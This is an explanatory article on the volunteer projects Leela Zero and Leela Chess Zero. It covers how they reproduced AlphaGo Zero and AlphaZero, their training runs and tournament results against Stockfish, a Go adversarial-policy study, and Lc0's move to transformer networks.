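# Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero: volunteer reproductions of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

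## How volunteers rebuilt AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero are free, open-source programs that play Go and chess, respectively. Both learned by playing against themselves, and volunteers supplied most of the computing by running a small client program on their own machines. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero in October 2017. Gary Linscott, one of the developers of the chess engine Stockfish, adapted it to chess in January 2018. Here, "Lc0", the short name for Leela Chess Zero, means a neural network together with a tree search, and "Lc0 network" means the network alone, choosing a move without any search.

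On 19 October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, described AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go without studying human games. That December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. DeepMind published papers but did not release the code or the trained networks, so anyone who wanted such a program, or wanted to check that the method worked, had to rewrite the code and repeat the training.

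### The method

A deep neural network takes a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the game's result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

The program improves on them with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which keeps a tree of positions and repeats one cycle many times. As Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets it out, the search walks down from the current position, at each step taking the move with the highest score:

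Q + c × P × √N(parent) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(parent) is the number of visits to the position before it. When the search reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the averages back up the path.

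The constant c controls how much the search explores. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and c is 2.5. A move with P = 0.4, 60 visits and an average value of 0.1 scores about 0.26. A second move with P = 0.05, two visits and an average value of 0 scores about 0.42, so the search tries it next. If c is 0.5, the scores are about 0.13 and 0.08, and the search tries the first move again. After a fixed number of simulations per move (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's training, 800 in AlphaZero's), the program plays the most visited move. In training games it can instead pick a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits.

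Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce a loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result and v is the value the network predicted; π is the share of the search's visits that each move received, and p is the probability the policy gave that move. The first term pulls the value toward the result, the second pulls the policy toward the visit counts, and the third, scaled by a constant λ, discourages very large weights. Since the search usually chooses better moves than the raw policy, training the policy to match the search tends to improve it. A better policy in turn improves the search, and the cycle repeats.

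AlphaGo Zero generated its self-play games with the best network so far, and replaced that network only when a new one won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights.

### Leela Zero and the 1,700 years

The day after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers, tried to work out what a repetition would cost. He had reconstructed the larger of DeepMind's two networks, with 40 blocks (groups of layers), and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a top consumer graphics card of the day. The card took 93 seconds over 2,000 batches of eight positions. A move with 1,600 simulations needs 200 such batches, hence 9.3 seconds, against the 0.4 seconds that DeepMind reported. DeepMind had used 29 million games for its final result. Pascutto did not know their average length and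 guessed 200 moves:

9.3 seconds × 200 × 29 million ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

The arithmetic is right, given those inputs. The figure assumes one card playing one game after another and leaves out the time needed to train the network, so it measures the amount of work rather than predicting a finish date. At DeepMind's 0.4 seconds a move, the same games would take a single machine about 74 years, so DeepMind must have run hundreds of machines in parallel. Pascutto hoped for ten volunteers, or eighty with luck, which would have reduced the time to between 20 and 170 years.

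Pascutto lowered his estimate after replies on the list and second thoughts of his own. A network with half the blocks and half the filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) needs about an eighth of the computation, and running 400 simulations a move instead of 1,600 cuts the work by another factor of four. Together these changes reduced the total by a factor of 32, to roughly 53 card-years. Pascutto noted that starting small would waste nothing, because a bigger network could later train on the small one's games. He also found that the training itself took little time. One card could produce a new network every four and a half hours, but would need eight and a half days to play the 400 games that tested it. Playing games was therefore the bottleneck, and strangers can easily share that work because no game in a batch depends on any other.

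Pascutto released Leela Zero, without trained weights, on 25 October 2017, six days after the AlphaGo Zero paper. In its documentation, he called it "a fairly faithful reimplementation" of DeepMind's system. He made one small correction to the inputs, because DeepMind's design made the edge of the board slightly easier to detect when black was to move.

Leela Zero's networks grew from one block and eight filters in November 2017 to 40 blocks and 256 filters in the last network. As in AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the current best only if it scored 55% against it in a match of up to 400 games. The server stopped a match early once the outcome was statistically clear. In April 2018, Leela Zero came third in a computer Go tournament in Fuzhou, China.

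In May 2018 Facebook's researchers released their own reproduction, ELF OpenGo, with code and a trained network. Leela Zero's volunteers soon began generating games with the ELF network as well, and the project added them to its training data. ELF OpenGo had also learned by self-play, so the data still contained no human games. But some of Leela Zero's strength now came from computation in Facebook's data centre, which makes the project less clear evidence of what volunteers could achieve with their own computers.

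The last version of the program, 0.17, appeared in April 2019. In *Leela Zero has less and less people helping to train*, on a Go forum, ez4u (2020) recalled that Pascutto had met his aims and wanted to end the training in 2019, but others wanted to continue to DeepMind's total of about 30 million games. The first 20 million had taken around two and a half years. By July 2020 the volunteers' output had fallen to 2,500 to 3,500 games a day. At that rate, the remaining 10 million would have taken roughly another decade. The server closed on 15 February 2021.

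### The chess project

Linscott announced the chess version on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers, on 9 January 2018. He had working code and a very small network, but no training server yet. Pascutto pointed out in *Announcing lczero* that the chess project could take shortcuts, such as a head start from Stockfish's games, and explained why he had taken none in Go. Learning from the rules alone makes these projects useful as a test of DeepMind's claim, but Pascutto didn't think it was necessarily the best method. He chose it partly to avoid "endless discussions" about which improvements to adopt, because a volunteer project cannot repeat its whole training for every proposal.

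According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, a team around Alexander Lyashuk soon rewrote the engine to make it faster, and the new version was called Lc0.

A volunteer's client downloads the current network from the central server. Lc0 then plays both sides of a game, searching around 800 positions per move, with some randomness so that the games differ. For every position the client records the board, the share of visits each move received (π in the loss formula) and, once the game is over, the result (z). The client uploads the game and starts another. Meanwhile, a training machine gathers uploaded games into a batch, adjusts the weights and publishes a new network for the clients to download. In autumn 2018 a batch contained 32,000 games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018).

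Only the game-playing is distributed among volunteers. A few people run the training in one place, and when something breaks there, the volunteers' graphics cards sit idle.

The project organises its work in training runs, each one a continuous course of training with its own settings and series of networks. The first main run used 15 blocks and 192 filters. After about two months the engine played at around 2700 Elo on good hardware, the chess writer Albert Silver (2018), in *Leela Chess Zero*, reported in April. (Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts the expected score; 2700 is the level of leading human grandmasters.)

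The next big run, test10, used AlphaZero's network size, 20 blocks and 256 filters. It trained on about 52 million games, a little more than AlphaZero's 44 million, and its strength levelled off in late August 2018. After a vote among the volunteers, the developers started again from random play with test20. Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018) lists the bugs they had found by then. Lc0 had been unable to use the count of moves toward the fifty-move draw rule. It had also sometimes reused a stored evaluation for a position reached by another route, although the network's output depends on the preceding moves. Test10 had still become a strong player, so the method seems fairly tolerant of implementation errors.

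Leela Chess Zero's training was sensitive to wrong settings. DeepMind had not stated the exploration constant c for AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so for the run called test20 the developers used the original AlphaGo's value of 5. Early in the run, the network's prediction error rose sharply when it should have fallen, and the volunteers' machines stood idle while the developers spent more than a day adjusting parameters. The developers expected test20 to overtake an earlier run, test10, in six or seven weeks, but suspended it after eleven. Its successor, test30, kept c at 5 and added a correction to the policy to offset that value's side effects.

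Progress was also hard to measure. The rating on the project's front page came from games between its own networks. Over one stretch of about 300 networks in test20, that rating fell a long way while results against other engines held steady or improved.

### What DeepMind had left out

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) announced the full paper in *AlphaZero* on 6 December 2018. The Leela Chess Zero project told its volunteers that the paper came with pseudocode for the training. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) lists the details that mattered most. DeepMind's value for c was 2.4, about half of the volunteers' guess. AlphaZero's search treated untried moves as losses, while Lc0 had estimated their value from the position before them. In training games, AlphaZero chose moves at random only for each side's first 15 moves and then always played the best one, while Lc0 had kept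 choosing at random until the end of the game.

Because of that last difference, Lc0 tended to overestimate its chances of winning drawn endgames. Pascutto explained on TalkChess that the random moves led one side to blunder sooner or later in a drawn ending. The side with the advantage then won, and the network learned to evaluate such positions as wins. The 2017 preprint had stated only that moves "are selected in proportion to the root visit count" and did not mention a cut-off.

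The treatment of untried moves depended on the scale used for results. DeepMind's papers describe a scale from −1 to 1 and give an untried move the value 0, a draw. In the thread where Laskos (2018), in *Alphazero news*, compared the two programs, the DeepMind engineer Matthew Lai explained that the search itself used a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a loss. Pascutto replied that he had read it that way at first but changed it after others pointed to the papers. The scale also affects c, since the same constant counts for half as much when the values spread twice as wide. Leela Chess Zero's primer still describes AlphaZero as starting untried moves at a draw, which contradicts Lai.

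A rebuild like this can test whether a program can learn strong play from the rules alone and whether the published description was enough to build one. The results show fairly clearly that a program can learn this way. The best evidence is test10, which began from random play and ran on code DeepMind did not help write, with bugs and guessed settings. Its networks were still winning tournament divisions in late 2018.

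The description was enough to build a strong program, but apparently not one as strong as AlphaZero. A year after the preprint, Laskos estimated from his own tests that Lc0 had to search about two and a half times as fast as AlphaZero, relative to Stockfish, to get similar results. The volunteers also had help outside the papers. In *Alphazero news*, Lai, posting as matthewlai (2018), wrote that DeepMind had by then released more or less all the relevant details, and he offered to clear up remaining confusion about the pseudocode.

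Nobody knows how much each missing detail had held the project back. In December 2018 the developers tried several of the new settings partway through the test30 run. They concluded that AlphaZero's parameters were good and that changes made mid-run give results that are hard to interpret. The project's best network was almost six months old and contributors were gradually leaving, so the developers stopped experimenting to get a stronger network out before a tournament deadline. A laboratory could have tested the old and new settings in parallel from the same starting point, but the volunteers could only generate enough games for about one large run at a time.

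### Later runs and stored games

The next main run, test40, began in February 2019 with DeepMind's details available. That May, a side branch of it won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest between chess programs. The branch was no longer a pure rebuild, because its trainers had corrected the results of training games with endgame tablebases, according to Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019). These tablebases list the outcome under perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. They are calculated exhaustively from the rules and contain no human judgement, but they don't come from self-play.

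The developers tried new ideas on small networks in the test50 series. The first of these runs had separate predictions for win, draw and loss, a new format for the policy, longer searches in complicated positions and AlphaZero's treatment of untried moves. It was the only one tested by June 2019 that beat the baseline, but because it combined four changes, nobody could tell which had helped. The next main run, test60, used 24 blocks and 320 filters. By June 2020 it had been running for almost a year on hundreds of contributors' computers, according to a reply to Guyus (2020) in the project's mailing list thread *New Neural Network From Scratch*.

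By then volunteers had started to train new networks on stored self-play games by supervised learning, which means fitting a network to a fixed set of examples, and the strongest networks now came from this method instead of directly from the self-play loop. One of these, trained on test60's games, won TCEC in April 2020. Leela Chess Zero's *What are networks and runs?* gives the reasons. A self-play run can last half a year because the games arrive and improve slowly, while training on existing games takes a week or two, so people can try many configurations and use the data in any order. A network in the loop also has to generate good training games, which is a different aim from playing as well as possible.

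"Supervised" can mislead here, because the training examples are still the program's own games, not human ones. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) describes the same division of labour, in which self-play networks supply the data and stronger networks trained on that data play in tournaments. Leela Chess Zero still works this way. The networks that its *Networks and Runs* lists as strongest, now transformers, learned from the games of test80, a run that began in April 2022. According to the project's record of the runs, test80 started with a network already trained on an earlier run's games, not from random play. The recent networks are therefore evidence about how to build a strong engine, but only indirect evidence about learning from scratch.

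Leela Chess Zero had passed 2.5 billion self-play games by June 2025 and was adding about a million a day. If that pace has held, the total in December 2026 is around 3 billion, nearly seventy times as many as AlphaZero used.

### Time and cost

Other groups also reproduced the method. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on about 2,000 GPUs (graphics processors) for about two weeks, or 77 GPU-years. This is far below Pascutto's figure of 1,700, mostly because Facebook used a network half as deep, ran it on faster chips and batched the work better. Minigo, an open-source Go program trained on Google's cloud machines, had problems similar to Lc0's. Early in its second run, its developers found that they had set up the normalisation of some layers incorrectly. They also kept changing the code throughout the run, so it was not a controlled experiment either.

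The programmer David Wu started KataGo to improve on AlphaZero's method. Besides the game's result, its network learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. In 2019 it passed ELF OpenGo's strength after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, with roughly a fiftieth of the computing ELF OpenGo used. According to KataGo's training history, three large private runs were followed by a public run on volunteers' computers, which was still going in 2024.

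For comparison, the smaller AlphaGo Zero network took 4.9 million games and about three days, the figures given in lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024).

| Program | Computing | Self-play games | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | DeepMind's TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 4.9 million | 3 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs for self-play | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Leela Zero | volunteers' computers | first 20 million | about 2.5 years |
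| Lc0, up to the end of test10 | volunteers' computers | 67 million | under 8 months |
| ELF OpenGo | about 2,000 GPUs | about 20 million | about 2 weeks |
| Minigo, second run | Google cloud GPUs | at least 2 million | about 4 weeks |
| KataGo, 2019 run | fewer than 30 GPUs | about 4 million | 19 days |

The programs differ in game, hardware and final strength, so the rows give only orders of magnitude and don't rank the programs, but they roughly show how fast the capability spread. Working code for Go existed within a week of the paper. A company with enough GPUs had a superhuman program with public weights in about seven months. The chess volunteers, who had to guess at missing constants and wait for games to come in slowly, took until 2020 to pass AlphaZero's published strength, as Haque notes, and by then they had added several features that AlphaZero never had. Withholding the code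 seems to have delayed people very little. Withholding a few constants probably delayed the chess project by some months, and the computing caused a longer delay than either.

Board games are close to the best case for reproducing a system from its published paper. The rules are a perfect simulator, so volunteers can generate the training data with computing alone and don't need access to a private collection. The final position determines the winner without a human judge. A game is a small file, so home computers with ordinary connections can contribute, and the network fits on a single consumer graphics card. Progress is easy to measure by playing matches. The developers also had relevant experience. Pascutto had already written a chess engine and a Go engine, and Linscott had built Fishtest, the system through which volunteers lend their computers to test changes to Stockfish. A published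 paper would leave much more of the work undone if a capability depended on private data or slow physical experiments.

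## Matches against Stockfish and other opponents

### DeepMind's matches

In December 2017 Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, which had won TCEC the year before. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo. It searched 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish uses alpha–beta search, which abandons a line as soon as it finds proof that another is better. Most chess programmers believed that this kind of search was inherently superior for chess, and the match gave them a reason to doubt it.

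Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought the conditions had held his program back. Each side had exactly one minute per move, whereas Stockfish normally saves time on easy moves and uses it at critical moments. The version was a year old, and it ran on 64 threads, more than anyone had properly tested. Its hash table, which stores results for positions already searched, was only 1 GB. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish could fill the table's roughly 100 million entries in a few seconds and then had to overwrite earlier results.

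The grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Larry Kaufman (a developer of the engine Komodo) added that Stockfish had no opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. This objection seems weaker, because DeepMind also ran twelve 100-game matches from popular human openings. AlphaZero scored 61% in these (290 wins, 886 draws, 24 losses), not much less than from the starting position.

DeepMind addressed most of the objections in the full paper of December 2018. Stockfish now had 44 processor cores, a 32 GB hash table, endgame tablebases and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, which it could divide as it liked. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost 6. Stockfish needed ten times as much thinking time to match it. Romstad had predicted more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's lead was about 52 Elo, half the earlier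 figure, so the first match probably exaggerated the gap but correctly showed which engine was stronger.

DeepMind chose AlphaZero's opponent, and the newest Stockfish it tried dated from January 2018. Kaufman expected AlphaZero to lose to the then-current version, Stockfish 10, under TCEC conditions. Nobody outside DeepMind could test this, because DeepMind never released the program.

### Independent tests on unequal hardware

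Lc0 let people outside DeepMind test the AlphaZero method. At TCEC, the organisers choose the openings and hardware, each team enters its newest version, and viewers can follow every game live. Anyone can download Lc0 and its networks and rerun the match. However, these tournaments test the volunteers' implementation of the published method, not DeepMind's own program.

No agreed standard exists for fair hardware in matches between Lc0 and Stockfish, because Lc0's large networks need graphics cards to run fast, while Stockfish uses only ordinary processors. In season 17, TCEC gave Stockfish 88 processor cores and Lc0 four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. The organisers could equalise the price of the hardware or the electricity it uses. They could also copy the ratio of speeds in DeepMind's first match, where AlphaZero evaluated one position for every 875 of Stockfish's. But a larger network evaluates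 fewer positions per second and evaluates each one more accurately, so that ratio is of little use for networks of a different size.

Both kinds of engine have run on the same machine since season 23, according to John Kominek in Domagała's TalkChess thread *TCEC S24 hardware ?*. The match is still unequal because Stockfish doesn't use the graphics cards. Around season 25 the machine had two Intel 6230 processors and two A100 graphics cards, according to Kanizsa's thread *About next Sufi 25 on TCEC*. By early 2026 Lc0 had eight RTX 5090 cards. In *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, another forum member, Uski, put their price at about €20,000 and estimated that Stockfish would play as well on a €500 processor. Uski gave no test results. Nakamura had made a similar complaint about AlphaZero's hardware in 2017.

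### From last place to the title

Lc0 entered TCEC's lowest division in April 2018 and finished last, with one win, two draws and 25 losses. The win came when its opponent, Scorpio, crashed. But even the engines in that division play better than grandmasters. Grandmaster Andrew Tang scored only 4 points in 44 games against Lc0 in 2018, which corresponds to a gap of 400 Elo.

In August 2018 Lc0 won the fourth division of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) with 14 wins, 12 draws and 2 losses. The next season it won three divisions in a row, then reached the superfinal by drawing with Black against Stockfish in the last round of the top division. It lost the superfinal to Stockfish 49.5–50.5, the closest result in any TCEC superfinal.

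In May 2019 Lc0 won season 15's superfinal 53.5–46.5, becoming the first neural-network engine to take the title. It lost no games in the next season's Premier Division but missed the superfinal because it beat the weaker engines too rarely. It won nine games, while Stockfish and AllieStein won 14 each. AllieStein, a related engine, had its own search and a network that its developers had trained with Lc0's code on games between other engines. Lc0 regained the title in April 2020, winning 52.5–47.5 after taking six of the last ten games. It also won Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship in April 2019, and then four editions in a row between late 2019 and 2020.

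### After Stockfish adopted a neural network

Until 2020 Stockfish evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features chosen by its programmers, such as mobility and king safety. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu designed NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions for shogi engines and runs fast on ordinary processors. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update the stored result of the first layer instead of recalculating it.

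Stockfish's developers adopted NNUE in August 2020. Their next release, Stockfish 12, won ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11. (A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours swapped.)

Lc0 has not won a TCEC superfinal since. The table lists its results against Stockfish, and Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives the scores of the defeats.

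| Season | Ended | Lc0 won | Drawn | Lc0 lost | Lc0's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | 9 | 81 | 10 | 49.5 |
| 15 | May 2019 | 14 | 79 | 7 | 53.5 |
| 17 | April 2020 | 17 | 71 | 12 | 52.5 |
| 18 | July 2020 | 16 | 61 | 23 | 46.5 |
| 19 (first with NNUE) | October 2020 | 9 | 73 | 18 | 45.5 |
| 20 | February 2021 | 8 | 78 | 14 | 47 |
| 21 | August 2021 | 7 | 74 | 19 | 44 |
| 23 | November 2022 | 10 | 63 | 27 | 41.5 |
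| 24 | April 2023 | 16 | 64 | 20 | 48 |
| 25 | October 2023 | 23 | 50 | 27 | 48 |
| 26 | June 2024 | 17 | 52 | 31 | 43 |
| 27 | January 2025 | 18 | 47 | 35 | 41.5 |
| 28 | September 2025 | 21 | 43 | 36 | 42.5 |

Stockfish won season 18 with its old evaluation, so NNUE can't account for the whole turn in the results.

Other engines have also caught up with Lc0. It qualified for the TCEC season 28 superfinal only by beating a newcomer, Integral, in the last game of the division, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday*. After that season, Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* said at least six engines had a chance of reaching the next final.

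In TCEC season 29, in early 2026, Lc0 came third in the Premier Division with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and Reckless with 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Reckless, by Arseniy Surkov and two co-authors, had played its first TCEC event only the year before. Reckless lost the superfinal to Stockfish 41–59. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), Uri Blass pointed out that Lc0 had done better than that in each of its recent lost finals. Lc0 had also scored 50% against Stockfish in the season 29 Premier Division, but Blass discounted this because the two had played so few games.

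Lc0 has won some of TCEC's other events. It won the Cup, a knockout tournament, twice in 2019 and again in January 2023, when it beat an NNUE version of Stockfish 8.5–7.5. In 2024 it won two Swiss tournaments, in which each engine meets many opponents of similar standing. It reached the Cup final again in November 2026 with a newer network, but lost to Stockfish 11.5–12.5.

Stockfish has won every Chess.com championship since Lc0's last title in 2020. In the latest events, Lc0 finished fifth in blitz, fifth in rapid and ninth in bullet, the fastest format. Andrew Grant attributed one especially bad early standing to a faulty build of Lc0 and wrote that the organisers would replay the event. With the build corrected, Lc0 was still last of six after 52 semifinal games, with 23 points to Stockfish's 30.

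Lc0 seems to do worse in short games. From 2023 to 2025 it came second in all of Chess.com's rapid events, but between third and fifth in the bullet events. This agrees with DeepMind's 2017 finding that AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time. Hardware also matters. In *Lzero is number 5. engine?*, Uski estimated that Lc0 runs ten times as fast at TCEC as at Chess.com, and that doubling the processor cores from 128 to 256 adds only one or two Elo to an engine like Stockfish.

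Lc0 is no longer reliably the second-best engine overall, but it is probably still the strongest of those that use a large network on graphics cards to guide a tree search. The other seven engines in season 29's Premier Division all ran on CPUs.

### How much a hundred games can show

If s is a player's share of the points, the Elo difference is

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

For Lc0's win in season 15, s is 0.535 and D is about 24. This lead is small, and the match alone is weak evidence that Lc0 was the stronger engine. Lc0 won 14 of the 21 decisive games and Stockfish won 7. If the engines had been equal and each decisive game a coin toss, one or the other would have won at least 14 of the 21 about 19% of the time.

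Season 27 is stronger evidence, because Stockfish won 35 games and lost 18, a lead of about 60 Elo. Equal engines would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. In the nine superfinals between the two engines since Stockfish adopted NNUE, Stockfish won 227 games, lost 129 and drew 544. It scored 55.4% of the points, an average lead of 38 Elo. The chance of such a result between equal engines is below one in a million.

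The coin-toss calculation treats the games as independent, but they aren't. TCEC starts its games from slightly unbalanced openings, because otherwise nearly all would end in draws. To keep this fair, the engines play each opening twice and swap colours. If White wins both games, the pair ends 1–1 and provides little information about which engine is better, although it adds two decisive games to the count. The clearest evidence is a pair that one engine wins with both colours, as Lc0 did in games 61 and 62 of season 15. Pairing also cancels much of the luck of getting the better side, so the coin-toss figures probably overstate the role of chance.

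The openings also affect comparisons between seasons. The share of draws fell from 79% in season 15 to 47% in season 27, probably in large part because the openings were harsher. Lc0 won more games in its heavy defeat in season 27 than in either of its title wins, so wins alone are a poor measure of its progress.

Longer matches would help, but they are slow. Games in season 27 averaged 4 hours and 22 minutes, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), so a hundred games played without a break would take about 18 days. Accidents can decide faster matches. Lc0 beat Stockfish 50.5–49.5 in a 100-game blitz match without set openings during season 28, but Uski noted in *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* that Stockfish had run out of time in a winning position. If Stockfish had won that game, it would have won the match 50.5–49.5.

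### How the rivals merged

Stockfish's developers train its network on stored positions, each with a score for the network to predict. Many of those scores now come from Lc0 networks. The developers used over 100 billion positions of Lc0 evaluation data for version 18, according to its release notes. For version 19, released in September 2026, they trained on hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Lc0 network rescore all of them, according to that version's notes.

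In effect, a small network learns to imitate a large one. The large network's evaluations take a lot of computation, but the developers compute them only once, before training. During a game, Stockfish uses the small network to approximate those evaluations with a tiny fraction of the computation, and on the best hardware it can search over 500 million positions a second.

Stockfish has also evaluated positions with a neural network since the middle of 2020, so these matches are no longer between a neural engine and a conventional one. Lc0 uses a large network and searches relatively few positions selectively, while Stockfish uses a small network and searches very many with alpha–beta. Kaufman predicted in 2018 that the strongest engine would probably be a hybrid of neural networks and alpha–beta search. NNUE engines are such hybrids, although they do not use the graphics card.

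Stockfish's victories are good evidence that its combination of search and neural network is stronger than Lc0's on tournament hardware. They don't count against learning by self-play, because Stockfish now evaluates positions with networks trained on self-play games that Lc0's volunteers generated. The match results don't show how much of Stockfish's lead comes from that data and how much from its search.

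### Weaknesses that matches miss

A match score averages results against opponents that are trying to play well, and it can hide large errors in unusual positions. In a 2024 Chess.com rapid final, Lc0 drew a lost position by building a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish's evaluation stayed above +5, normally a winning advantage, for more than 100 moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues took a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

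The attacker played Go poorly, and human amateurs beat it easily. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

The attacker, trained only against KataGo, also won about 6% of its games against Leela Zero. A program that loses to amateurs, as the attacker does, would normally win almost none. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong amateur player, learned the attacker's strategy and beat Leela Zero with it. The weakness is therefore not unique to KataGo, although the attacker was far less effective against Leela Zero.

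KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no set of Elo ratings can predict all three results. Ordinary tournaments had not exposed KataGo's weakness, because the entrants were built to play good Go, not to search for one opponent's mistakes. For the same reason, TCEC results cannot show whether Lc0 has a comparable weakness in chess. Finding out would require training an opponent specifically against it.

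## Networks changed for strength, human-like play and piece odds

Stockfish improved by adopting a small network, while Lc0's developers rebuilt their large one. Other people adapted Lc0's code and networks, some to predict the moves humans play and others to beat humans after starting the game with a piece missing.

### From convolutions to transformers

AlphaZero's network and Lc0's main networks up to 2021 were convolutional. Each layer combines information about a square with information about the squares next to it. Information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven layers to reach a1, although a bishop can cross that diagonal in one move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), these networks often missed ideas that involve distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another.

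A transformer, the type of network used in large language models, lets every square draw on every other square directly. Lc0's transformers represent the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. A token is a list of numbers, which at first records mainly what stands on the square now and what stood there over the last seven plies (a ply is one move by one side). In each layer the network computes three vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a content vector c. Square i then gives square j the score

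s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + b(i, j)

where d is the length of the vectors. The network converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and square i receives the weighted average of all the content vectors. Each layer runs many such calculations side by side, called heads, and most heads come to follow the moves of one type of piece.

The attention bias, b(i, j), encodes how two squares are related on the board. Language models can let attention fade with distance because nearby words usually matter most, but this suits chess badly, where a rook on a1 has more to do with a8 than with b2. Lc0's developers first let the network learn one fixed bias for every pair of squares in each head. It then played as well as a network 50% larger and ran almost as fast as before.

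Their next version, smolgen, calculates new biases for each position. It reduces each of the 64 tokens to 32 numbers, joins these and compresses them into a summary of 256 numbers. It then uses the summary to produce 4,096 biases for each head, one for every ordered pair of squares. This lets the network weaken the links between distant squares when locked pawns block the lines, and strengthen them when the position opens. The developers estimated that smolgen helped as much as a further 50% increase in network size and slowed the network by 10%. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) call the same component Geometric Attention Bias in *Chessformer*. An announcement that Jung (2026) reposted in *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur* confirms that the two are the same.

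Leela Chess Zero's networks first used attention in the policy output, in 2022, according to the project's *2022 Progress!* (2023). The network computes two vectors for each square, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. The score for the move e2–e4 is the product of e2's starting vector and e4's destination vector. The resulting 64 × 64 table covers every move, except that a small addition is needed to specify which piece a pawn promotes to.

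The first full transformer, BT1 (August 2022), was only 13 Elo stronger without search than T78, the best convolutional network, but it had half the parameters (adjustable weights) and needed less than half the computation. BT2 added smolgen and more heads and led T78 by 123 Elo. BT4, from February 2024, led it by 270. Attention alone therefore mainly reduced the network's size and computation, and most of the gain in strength came with the later changes.

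### How much strength the new design added

Monroe developed these transformers for Lc0. He and his colleagues compared a transformer of 191 million parameters with a convolutional network of 195 million that Lc0 had used in tournaments. Each network played the move its policy ranked first, without any search. The transformer reached 2374 Elo and the convolutional network 2096, each with a margin of error of about 40 points. At those ratings, the transformer would be expected to score 83% against the convolutional network. It also used less computation, 7.6 billion operations per position against 12.5 billion. The ratings are calibrated to the published rating of a DeepMind network, so they don't translate directly into human ratings.

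The two networks probably differ in training data as well as design. The transformer learned from games from a 2024 training run, while the convolutional network matches the size and computation of T78, which dates from December 2021. Newer data may explain part of the gap, but probably not a large part, because in early experiments transformers reached nearly the same strength whether their training games came from convolutional networks or from other transformers.

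In a cleaner test, Monroe and colleagues changed only how the network represents the relations between squares. They trained small networks of about four million parameters on the same games for the same number of steps. The baseline network learned only a label for each square. A network with a bias that depends on the distance and direction between two squares was 40 Elo stronger than the baseline, and one with the board-dependent bias was 83 Elo stronger, each with a margin of 18. The board-dependent bias adds about 9% to the parameters and the computation, but that can't account for its lead, since a version cut to 2.5 million parameters still matched the baseline. It is less certain how much the bias contributes in a network nearly fifty times larger.

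In the full engine, with search, the transformer won by 105 to 112 Elo in three matches of 2,000 games. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 Elo in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. The transformer's advantage was less than half as large as it was without search, presumably because search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes. The games were very fast, with about 8, 16 or 32 seconds per side for the whole game, plus a small increment per move. The advantage could be smaller at TCEC, where games last for hours on much faster hardware.

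Small transformers can also be strong. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network of six million parameters that reached 2105 Elo without search, compared with 1620 for AlphaZero's network, while using about an eighth of the computation.

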